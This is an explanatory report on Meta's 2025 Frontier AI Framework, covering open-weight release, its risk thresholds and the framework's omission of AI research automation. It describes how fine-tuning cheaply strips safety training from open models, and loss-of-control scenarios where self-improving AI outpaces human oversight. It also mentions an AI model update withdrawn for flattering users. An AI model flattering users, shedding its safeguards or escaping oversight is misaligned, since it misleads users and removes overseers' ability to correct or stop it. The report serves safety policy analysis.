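# Meta's Frontier AI Framework, AI research automation and the limits on open release

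## Background: open models, safety frameworks and AI that does AI research

Meta's Frontier AI Framework (the 2025 framework), published on 3 February 2025, set out how Meta would test its most capable AI models for severe risks and what it would do with a model that failed. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but set no threshold for AI research automation, meaning AI that does the work of AI researchers and engineers with little human help, which may speed up AI progress. At the time, Meta was the best-known American company that let anyone download its strongest models. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released in this way. In April 2026 a successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework (the 2026 framework), added AI research automation.

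### Open and closed release

A language model is a very large neural network, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1, Meta's largest model of 2024, has 405 billion weights. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer.

In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights and offers the model through its own app or a paid interface for programmers. Every request passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, ban accounts or withdraw the model. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, a few days after launch, because the update flattered users too much. An open release puts the weights online, and other people then have copies on their own machines. OpenAI has also published an open-weight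 model, gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that this release was not reversible. A developer can ship filters with the weights, but users can switch them off.

A model's trained refusals are released with its weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of chosen examples. According to the survey of experiments in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model, for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues broke down safety training with roughly a hundred examples. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken refusals, so a well-meaning user may do this by accident.

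Researchers have had modest success so far in making weights resist this. The best methods for making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that leaving the dangerous material out of the original training data seems to hold up better. That may work for the biology of pathogens, but it is a poor fit for AI research automation, because developers want their models to know programming and machine learning.

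None of this settles whether open release is a bad idea. Outsiders can study an open model, adapt it to their own needs and run it on private data, and developers of closed models often use methods that people developed on open ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also argues that keeping weights private does not secure a model's safeguards, because researchers have stripped them from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers. That is true, but a company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect its customers' data and shut the service down, and it can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity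 to monitor models and act as they improved.

How much it matters to lose control over a file also depends on what the model can do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ so much in capability that the single label "open-weight" hides their risks. A developer that wants to release models openly therefore needs a way to tell which ones are too capable to release openly.

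### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its strongest models for severe risks and for responding when a model fails a test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

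Most safety frameworks work in roughly the same way. The developer describes a harm, decides what abilities a model would need to make that harm likely, tests for them, and commits to safeguards or a halt if the model has them. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

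The usual safeguards work best for closed models. Eleven of the twelve frameworks, including Meta's, contain measures to prevent theft of the weights, but these serve no purpose once the developer publishes them. The developer also can't monitor or ban people who run the model on their own hardware. For an open release, nearly all of the protection therefore depends on the decision whether to release the model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), nobody had articulated risk thresholds specific to open-weight models as late as November 2026, even though the missing safeguards call for a different margin of safety.

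Meta promised to write a framework at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted for governments and AI companies. Sixteen companies, including Meta, signed up to the commitments in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a framework explaining how it measures the risks of its most advanced models, when a severe risk would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and what it would do to stay short of that point. In the most extreme case, the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to take advice on the thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate, and to publish their frameworks before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework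 a week before that summit opened.

The commitments were voluntary, carried no penalty, and let each company choose which risks its framework would cover. The UK government gave misuse by bad actors as an example, but the signatories did not agree on a list of risks that every framework had to address. A company's framework could therefore omit AI research automation and still meet the commitments.

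### Why AI research automation counts as a risk

METR found three dangers most often in the published frameworks: biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research automation. It is easy to see why a company would worry about weapons and hacking. Research, by contrast, harms nobody by itself, and the case for treating its automation as a danger rests on what comes after:

1. A model becomes able to do research work: writing code, running experiments and, eventually, judging which experiments are worth running.
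2. Its developer runs many copies day and night, and AI progress speeds up. Better models do better research, so the speed-up may feed on itself, a process known as recursive self-improvement.
3. Testing and oversight, which move at the pace of people, fall behind. The developer ends up with models whose abilities it has not measured and whose work its staff cannot check.

The damage could take several forms. A model with dangerous skills in biology or hacking might arrive before anyone has prepared for it. Or people might permanently lose the ability to direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system, which is known as loss of control.

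Evaluators already have some trouble keeping up with AI progress. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its main test on a new model, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In May 2026 it warned that its tasks had become too easy to give reliable results for the strongest models. This is a small instance of oversight falling behind, and METR responded by building harder tasks, but faster progress would leave it less time to do so.

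The argument applies even if a developer only uses its model internally, which is where the ability is appearing first. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The company aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. A framework that applies only at release would not cover this internal use. Partly for that reason, OpenAI's own framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to deploy it.

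There are good reasons to doubt the argument, mostly about how quickly progress would accelerate. AI research has many bottlenecks, and OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments. The company also points out that an automated AI researcher could work on safety, though it is unclear whether that would keep oversight level with capability.

### How far models have come

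The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives a model tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, most of which skilled people have already done against the clock, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance of success is one half, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The number describes the difficulty of the tasks. People often mistake it for the length of time a model can work alone, but models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

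OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, has a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. The May 2026 warning concerned horizons above 16 hours, which METR's tasks could not measure reliably. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure for METR with tasks that take people far longer, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon had doubled every four months in METR's original plot, and the update found that models were still improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers.

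Much research has neither clear instructions nor answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America reported that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the results useful. But the models have improved at this kind of work, with METR rating the newest ones "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Figures from inside the companies are also lower than METR's. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours. The company acknowledges that its models do worse on these tasks than on those in METR's original set, which are less difficult and easier to check, and people disagree about how to interpret the gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,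 calculated that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A more direct approach is to ask whether AI has already sped up AI progress, as METR did at Anthropic in October 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent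 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. If a description of the work could do that, the model behind the work would accelerate them far more. Publishing the weights of a model that can automate research would give that ability to every developer with enough hardware, including those with no safety framework, and nobody could monitor its use or take the model back. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, so developers may soon have to decide whether to release such a model. However, research requires computing power as well as skill, so a downloaded model would probably be most useful to companies and states that already own large data centres. Some people are also more afraid of a single company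 holding the ability alone, which wide access would prevent.

### Meta in early 2025

Meta had built its AI strategy on open release. It offered the first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody leaked the weights. Llama 2 followed in July 2023, free for most commercial uses, and Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, came close to the best closed models of the day. Meta called these models open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, disagreed because the Llama licence restricts their use. A company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of a model's release must ask Meta for permission to use it, and an acceptable use policy forbids work on weapons, among other things. The policy gives Meta a legal claim against anyone who breaks it, but no technical means of stopping them.

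Openness also suited Meta's business. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it lost little revenue by giving models away. Outside programmers improved tools that Meta used itself, and Meta avoided depending on a rival's platform, an argument Zuckerberg made in a public letter in July 2024. A safety framework that required Meta to keep a model closed would therefore conflict with the reasons Meta had given for building Llama in the open, as well as delay a product.

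## How the 2025 framework chose its risks and decided on release

Meta wrote the 2025 framework on the assumption that it would keep releasing models openly. Meta's announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), argues for open source before describing any risks, and calls open-sourcing AI essential to America's lead in technology. In the framework itself, Meta (2025) explained how it would choose the harms to guard against, test a model for them, and decide whether the results ruled out a release.

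### Starting from outcomes

Most AI companies set thresholds for biological risks by capability, according to the *Issue Brief* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Meta. Under this approach, a company names something a model might be able to do and takes precautions once a model can do it.

Meta's staff started with a list of catastrophic outcomes and worked backwards to threat scenarios, which describe how a person or group might use a model to cause one of these outcomes. From each scenario they derived enabling capabilities, the abilities a model would need for its role in the scenario. For example, if the outcome is an automated break-in at a well-defended company, the scenario is a complete attack that is much faster or cheaper than one by hired criminals, and one enabling capability is solving hard hacking exercises as reliably as a professional.

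Meta defended this approach by arguing that the same capability can do good or harm. A model that knows a lot of virology could help a vaccine researcher as well as an attacker, so a rule based on knowledge alone might hold back useful models that endanger nobody. Meta also expected a list of outcomes to stay useful longer than a list of capabilities, and it wanted to focus on the most urgent dangers rather than on what it called "theoretical risks".

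The framework's weakness is that Meta tests for a danger only after somebody has thought of it and worked out how it could come about. Collman, Rogero and Brewer complained in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that Meta and four other developers had listed the risks they could foresee without estimating the total risk. Meta did plan to hold workshops, with outside experts where relevant, to identify new outcomes, possibly in entirely new areas of risk, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praised it for this. But Meta gave no timetable for the workshops, and it could remove outcomes from its list as well as add them.

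To get onto the list, an outcome had to meet four criteria:

- Plausible: Meta can identify a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one threat scenario along it.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome, as Meta describes it, with existing tools and resources.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the effects immediately, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent them once the outcome had occurred.

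The plausibility criterion rules out any danger that Meta cannot simulate, however serious. An old crime can count as "net new" if AI makes it much cheaper, because Meta's descriptions include the scale of the harm, the kind of attacker and the cost. This is presumably why online fraud is on the list. It is less clear how fraud meets the criterion of instantaneous or irremediable harm, since the losses build up over time and banks and police can respond.

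OpenAI adopted very similar criteria in its own 2025 framework, reportedly drawing on Meta's (*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, 2025). It used them to select biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as risks. Meta had no threshold for AI self-improvement.

Meta's criteria produced six outcomes, three for cybersecurity and three for chemical and biological weapons (CB):

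| Outcome | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Cyber 1 | A model breaks into a well-defended corporate network, from start to finish, without human help. |
| Cyber 2 | A model finds critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software and reliably exploits them before defenders can fix them. |
| Cyber 3 | Automated, long-running scams do widespread economic damage to people or companies. |
| CB 1 | People with low or moderate skill gain known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact. |
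| CB 2 | Highly skilled groups gain high-impact biological weapons comparable to known ones. |
| CB 3 | Highly skilled groups develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities. |

Meta did not think its models could do any of this yet. It withheld the detailed steps of each scenario because it had not worked out how to balance transparency against security.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a website about AI companies' safety practices, thought the bar for the cyber outcomes looked very high. Cyber 2, for instance, concerns flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find, on average. A model that quickly found flaws that would take such a team two weeks would not meet that bar, even though it would be useful to criminals.

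All six outcomes involve somebody misusing a model. Three days after the framework came out, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025). The group said it was strange that Meta had ignored how AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, might lead to catastrophe. It credited Meta with considering attackers both with and without government backing.

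### From the first test to the decision

Before building a model, Meta would choose a reference class of existing models, from Meta or elsewhere, with similar expected abilities, uses and computing needs. Staff would use this class throughout development to judge whether the new model was progressing as expected and which tests it needed. If they expected the model to go well beyond the best existing ones, they would look for new threats in advance.

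Meta would first test an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, to confirm that it lacked the enabling capabilities for any threat scenario. Meta called this an "absence validation test". If the model lacked these capabilities, training would continue and staff would keep monitoring it. Otherwise, Meta would test whether the model could actually enable someone to carry out the relevant scenario.

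Meta described these first tests as checking whether "all" of the enabling capabilities were present. The Center for AI Policy objected that a model could help with one important step of an attack and still stay below the threshold. This partly misreads the framework. The word "all" applies to when Meta would test the full scenario, and a model could reach the high threshold just by greatly improving performance on key tasks. Meta could also run deeper tests whenever the reference class or earlier results suggested a need, but it did not have to. It might therefore never run the test that would show how dangerous a model was if the model had some dangerous skills but not all of the enabling capabilities.

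The deeper tests could include uplift studies, in which one group of people attempts a task with the model's help and a control group attempts it with existing resources such as textbooks, the internet and older AI models. The difference between their results is the uplift. Meta also planned to red-team a model once it was good enough at relevant skills, meaning that experts would deliberately try to get harmful help out of it.

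Meta promised to take the planned release into account in its tests. Staff would equip the model with the tools and supporting software that an attacker might currently use to make it more capable. The rule is sensible, especially for open models, which people can modify. However, it covers only tools that exist at the time of testing, and a published model stays available as better ones are developed.

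Meta's planned safeguards included fine-tuning the model, filtering out misuse, blocking sanctioned users and access from certain places, and releasing in stages to give others time to prepare. Most of these depend on Meta controlling access, and users of an open model can undo the fine-tuning.

Meta would usually repeat its tests near the end of training and then assess the residual risk, the risk that remained after safeguards. A leadership team would then ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. Outside experts could contribute where Meta thought it appropriate, but Meta made the decision itself.

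None of these steps had a pass mark. Meta held that no fixed set of numbers could show when a model was good enough at the enabling capabilities, and that the science of evaluation was too weak to measure uplift definitively. Instead, experts would discuss the evidence, and senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment.

Meta's rivals were not much more precise. The Frontier Model Forum found that every company with a biological threshold relied on a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which left developers to use their judgement. Collman and colleagues did not think the difficulty of estimating risk excused this, and pointed out that NASA and other mature organisations publish estimates of catastrophic failure even when they have to guess. A guessed probability would not have improved Meta's tests, but it would have committed Meta to a limit before it had a finished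 model it wanted to release. Without a stated probability, an outsider could read every test result and still not know whether Meta had broken its own rule.

### The three thresholds

After testing, Meta would assign the model to one of three thresholds. There was no "low" threshold, so every model was at least moderate.

| Threshold | Meta's test | What Meta would do | Who would have access |
|---|---|---|---|
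| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario. | Release it, with safeguards suited to the test results and the type of release. | Depends on the type of release |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario, but does not enable anyone to carry one out. | Keep it back and apply mitigations to bring the risk down to moderate. | A core research team |
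| Critical | The model uniquely enables someone to carry out a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context. | Stop development while it looks for mitigations and for other barriers to the outcome. | A small number of experts |

Meta promised to protect a critical model from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Oddly, its promise to protect high-risk models had no such condition. When deciding how to develop and release models below the critical threshold, Meta would also weigh benefits against risks, though it admitted that it could not measure the benefits precisely either.

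Suppose Meta trains a model that is very good at helping novices with laboratory biology, and plans to release the weights. Early tests show strong biological knowledge, so Meta brings in experts for red teaming and then runs an uplift study on harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. Novices who use the model do much better than the control group, though they still can't complete a whole threat scenario. Meta's experts discuss the results, and senior staff agree that the uplift is significant, which makes the model high-risk. Only a core research team may use it, and Meta may not release it until mitigations have reduced the risk to moderate.

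If Meta trained a high-risk model to refuse dangerous requests and filtered its inputs and outputs, these safeguards might be enough for a moderate rating behind Meta's own interface. They would not be enough for an open release, because users could remove them. If Meta kept its promise to test for the type of release it planned, the model would still be high-risk as a download, and Meta would have to offer it as a closed product or not at all.

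This is a real restriction and a significant sacrifice for Meta. Stein-Perlman read the framework similarly, though he objected to its exceptions. He thought Meta was mostly promising not to publish the weights of a dangerous model, and to protect any outside access reasonably well against users who try to get around the safeguards.

### Comparison with existing models

The model in this example would get a different rating if the control group had better tools. Because Meta counted existing AI models among the resources available to the control group, uplift in the framework amounts to

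uplift = P(success with the new model) − P(success with existing resources, including existing AI)

If 10% of novices succeed at some task with textbooks and the internet, and 40% succeed with Meta's new model, the uplift is 30 percentage points. If another company has already released a model with which 35% succeed, the uplift of Meta's model falls to 5 points. Its rating may then drop from high to moderate, even though the model is as capable as before. Under this measure, ten releases in a row, each adding 5 points, would take the success rate from 10% to 60% without any single release looking significant.

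Companies measured uplift against different baselines. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic with the online resources available in 2023, while Amazon, like Meta, used whatever was currently available. The forum noted that a fixed year keeps the standard from shifting but may become too inflexible as the world changes.

A good argument for Meta's choice is that withholding a model protects hardly anyone if people can already download an equally dangerous one. The argument is weaker when the existing model is closed, because attackers get less from it than from the same model without safeguards. A fair control group would have to use the closed model with its safeguards on. Stein-Perlman included this qualification when he called the baseline a loophole through which Meta could release a model if an existing one was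 similarly dangerous given how its developer had deployed it. Meta did not specify how it would make the comparison.

The critical threshold also depends on other models because it uses the phrase "uniquely enable". The Center for AI Policy asked whether a model would still count as uniquely enabling an attack if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same. In its appendix, Meta defined the phrase to mean that the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means two equally dangerous models could each keep the other below the threshold.

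A model that enables an attack, but is not the only one that can, doesn't fit the high threshold either, because that threshold is only for models that do not enable anyone to carry out a threat scenario. If the uplift study compares it with the other dangerous model, it may even be rated moderate, which means Meta can release it. Meta probably didn't intend this, and its reviewers could have treated such a model as high-risk anyway. But the gap appears when several companies have dangerous models, which is when a framework most needs to be clear.

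### Mitigation and re-rating

A model that uniquely enabled an attack would count as critical only if Meta found that it could not mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". Stein-Perlman thought this would make it easy for Meta never to stop development, because it could narrow the proposed context or point out that very aggressive safeguards would make the model safe, even if they made it much less useful.

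If Meta plans to release such a model openly and finds that no safeguard would work, it can instead limit the model to internal use by a few dozen employees. Outsiders then have no access, so the risk of misuse falls, and the critical threshold may no longer apply. This is defensible for the six outcomes on Meta's list, because criminals would need access to the model to misuse it. But it requires good protection against theft, which Meta promised for a critical model only where commercially practicable. The rule also doesn't suit dangers that arise from internal use itself.

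If a model reached the critical threshold, Meta would pause development, try to mitigate the risk and look for other barriers between the threat scenario and the catastrophic outcome. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new threat scenarios and test the model again, after which the model could move down from critical to high. If it found none, development would stay paused until Meta had adequate mitigations.

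Meta's reason was that a disaster usually takes many steps. For example, an attack might require both planning, which a model can now do, and specialist equipment, which remains out of reach. The model would not by itself make the attack possible, so stopping all work on it might be excessive. Re-rating the model lets Meta resume development but not publish it straight away, because high-risk models also stay private.

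It is still awkward for a company to rewrite its rule just when the rule would stop it. A barrier can also disappear later, when equipment gets cheaper or another model solves the remaining step. Meta can test the model again if it has only continued training, but it has no useful response if it has since rated the model moderate and published the weights. Meta reserved the option to re-evaluate models under later versions of the framework, but it could not recall published copies after a worse rating. It listed better monitoring of open models after release among the areas needing more research.

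A deeper problem is that Meta described threat scenarios inconsistently. Some passages call them "potentially sufficient" to produce a catastrophic outcome. Others call each scenario an essential part of the path to the outcome, and conclude that a model which cannot enable the scenario cannot be used to cause the catastrophe. That conclusion follows if the scenario is necessary, though a model that enables a necessary step may still not lead to the outcome. If the scenario is only sufficient, a model that enables it is very dangerous, but one that cannot might still enable some other route.

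Meta's reassuring conclusion is justified only if every route to the outcome requires the scenario, which is hard to show for something as varied as a cyberattack. The test must also be reliable. Collman and colleagues argued that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later make it more capable with better methods or further training.

### Which models the framework covered

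Meta defined the models that would go through this process in two ways. The opening section applied the framework to Meta's most advanced models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, but the appendix defined frontier AI as models that "exceed" those capabilities.

The difference in wording is small, but it matters a lot for a company that is not in the lead. Under the appendix definition, a Meta model that only equalled the best from OpenAI or Google would fall outside the framework, and a model slightly behind them would fall outside both definitions. Such a model could still be dangerous to publish. If the strongest models are closed, the strongest open one may be the most capable model that anyone can run without supervision, even if it is several months behind.

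A reader could reasonably treat the opening section as the rule and the appendix as careless drafting, since Meta offered the definitions only as an aid to understanding. The uncertainty began to matter in practice two months later, when Meta released its next models.

### Llama 4

Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a page in Microsoft's catalogue of AI models, reproduces much of Meta's model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. The card lists three "critical risks": help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials; child safety; and cyberattacks.

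Some of the testing described in the Llama 4 model card closely resembles the framework. Meta's staff used threat modelling to identify the abilities a model would need for a catastrophic cyberattack, then built challenges to test for them. For chemical and biological weapons, they used expert-designed evaluations to assess whether Llama 4 could meaningfully increase what attackers could do. But this part of the card mentions neither the framework nor a risk threshold.

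Meta did give a conclusion for cyberattacks, writing in the card that the models do not introduce risk that could plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta described the tests but not the results. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which quotes the card at length in its *Meta Transparency Report*, gave Meta credit for publishing risk thresholds but none for its risk evaluation, because Meta had not disclosed the results of its residual risk assessments.

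The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared the card with those of six other developers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that Meta gave minimal detail and no quantitative results for its biological, chemical and cyber testing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each reported ratings for at least some of their results under their own safety frameworks, but the institute recorded no such rating for Meta. It counted about one page on severe risks in Meta's card, compared with 8 in Google DeepMind's, 16 in OpenAI's and 36 in Anthropic's. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had reported no biological, chemical or cyber tests. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post from AI Lab Watch, criticised Meta for not sharing the results of its Llama 4 tests.

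Meta may well have assessed Llama 4 under the framework without publishing the rating. It released the weights, which the framework allowed only for models rated moderate risk, so if Meta assessed the model and followed its own rules, the rating was moderate. Alternatively, Meta may not have considered Llama 4 frontier AI under one of its definitions of the term. The public record does not show which explanation is correct, and Meta did not breach the framework by not publishing a rating, because the framework did not require one for each model.

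### Code World Model

Meta did publish a rating for a smaller model later in 2025. Code World Model is an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, built for writing and reasoning about code. *CWM* (2025), the paper that introduced it, placed it within the moderate threshold for the framework's cyber, chemical and biological risks. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the details.

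Meta compared the model with three open models that people could already download: its own Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The cyber tests included multiple-choice questions and three sets of practical exercises, in which each model had ten attempts at each challenge.

| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
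| Questions on hazardous cyber knowledge, correct | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Cybench, professional-level hacking exercises, solved out of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Hack The Box, practice machines fully broken into, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta's private software exploitation tasks, solved out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Code World Model performed about as well as the other models, and Meta reported a similar result for biology and chemistry. Meta concluded that releasing the model's weights was unlikely to meaningfully increase existing risks.

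The report is far more informative than the Llama 4 card, and Meta was frank about its limits. The models had only basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt, and none faced a realistic corporate network with active defenders, which is the scenario Cyber 1 covers. The low scores matter less than the comparison with other models, because Meta argued for release on the grounds that Code World Model was no more dangerous than models already in circulation, not that it was harmless. This argument applies the framework's moving baseline.

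Meta also left out malicious fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a model to remove its safeguards or improve its harmful skills. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This is a bad assumption for an open model, because one expert can retrain the model and publish the result for everyone else. People could also retrain the three comparison models, so the omission may not have changed the rating, but Meta did not test whether Code World Model would gain more from retraining than those models. It said it intended to explore such tests in future.

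The comparison with Llama 4 Maverick is also a little uncomfortable, because Meta had released Maverick without publishing a risk rating or its results for dangerous capabilities, and a few months later used it as part of the baseline for judging that another release was safe.

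## Where AI research automation stood in the 2025 framework

Meta mentioned AI research automation once in the 2025 framework, in a sentence about preparing a model for testing. None of the six outcomes on its list involves AI research, and Meta wrote no threat scenario or risk threshold for it. A model could have matched Meta's own staff at AI research without this alone changing its rating.

### The single mention

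In section 4.2 of the 2025 framework, Meta says that testers will give a model the tools an attacker might use. They will also account for "enabling capabilities, such as automated AI R&D" (research and development), which might make it easier to improve the model.

If a model is mediocre at hacking but good at AI research, an attacker could have it collect hacking exercises, fine-tune a copy of itself on them and check whether the copy had improved. A test of the original model would understate the danger, and Meta wanted its testers to allow for this. METR's December 2025 survey of safety frameworks classed this part of Meta's framework as a point about elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities in a test. METR found that Meta did not treat AI research automation as a danger in its own right.

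The idea is good, especially for open models, which anyone can retrain. But Meta did not explain how testers should apply it, or how good at research a model would have to be before testers raised its rating. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests of Code World Model, so the results cannot reflect any help the model might give with such fine-tuning.

Meta also used the term "enabling capability" loosely. Its appendix defines an enabling capability as one that is essential to a threat scenario, but AI research is not among the examples Meta published for any scenario. It might be on the full lists, which Meta withheld, but this seems unlikely because an attacker whose model is already good at hacking has no need to improve it.

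### The four criteria

Meta published no assessment of AI research automation against its own four criteria. The result would depend heavily on which catastrophic outcome the assessment considered. One candidate is loss of control, and another is an attack in which someone uses a downloaded model to build a second model that is good at designing weapons. Faster AI progress is a weaker candidate because it is not a catastrophe in itself.

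The "plausible" criterion requires a causal path to the threat and a way to simulate it. There is a causal path to loss of control, though people disagree about how likely it is. Simulating it is harder. Each of Meta's scenarios has an attacker, whose attempt testers can imitate on a practice network or in a laboratory. Loss of control needs no attacker and would develop across a whole company over months. Testers can't rehearse the gradual failure of a company's oversight, but they can measure whether a model can do research work. METR lists two public tests of machine learning engineering, MLE-bench and RE-Bench.

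However, each scenario that Meta asked its testers to simulate covers only one essential part of the path to a catastrophe, and completing a research project without human help could have been such a part. The weapons outcome would be easier still to simulate. Testers could give the model a computing budget and a small open model, and ask it to make the small model much better at some harmless task that resembles weapons work. According to METR, the US government had already told its AI Safety Institute, in a national security memorandum on AI, to test whether models could automate the development of other models with dangerous cyber, biological or chemical abilities.

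Both the weapons outcome and loss of control would be bad enough to count as catastrophic. Meta could argue that its list already covers the weapons outcome, since the attacker ends up with the same weapons by a longer route. This is a reasonable argument for treating research ability as something that makes other dangers worse, as Meta did in its one sentence on the subject. The argument does not apply to loss of control, which the list does not cover.

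AI research automation meets the **net new** criterion most easily, because in February 2025 nobody could bring about either outcome with existing tools. The criterion's wording could still cause trouble later, because an outcome might no longer qualify once it starts to happen. If Meta had defined the outcome as a doubling in the speed of AI progress, the company might have had to remove it from the list by late 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before.

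The hardest criterion for AI research automation to meet is that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. People would not feel the effects of faster research immediately, so the harm would have to be irremediable. Loss of control is irremediable by definition, but the acceleration leading up to it can be remedied, because a company that notices it can slow down or stop using the model. Whether the danger meets the criterion therefore depends on whether the company would notice in time and be willing to stop.

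Open release makes the case much stronger, because a developer can't make everyone who has downloaded the weights stop too. So AI research automation fits Meta's last criterion best when the developer publishes its models, as Meta intended to do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, borrows from Meta's criteria and adds a fifth, that the company must be able to measure the capability. Unlike Meta, OpenAI decided that AI self-improvement posed a "distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk". It was worried about a rapid acceleration that would be hard to track, with severe consequences that would be hard to predict.

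The word "potentially" makes this easier to satisfy than the criterion itself, which requires severe harm to be immediate or inevitable. But Meta did not apply that criterion very strictly, since it put online fraud on its list. Meta's criteria therefore made it harder to include AI research automation but did not rule it out.

### "Theoretical risks"

The only reason Meta gave for keeping its list short was that it preferred to focus on urgent dangers over "theoretical risks". By theoretical risks it meant those from particular capabilities that the technology it was building might never plausibly present. Meta did not name these risks, so it never explained why it had left out AI research automation. Research automation does fit the description, since the worry begins with a capability and the harm comes several steps later. Meta also noted that experts disagreed considerably about how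 AI would develop and how soon.

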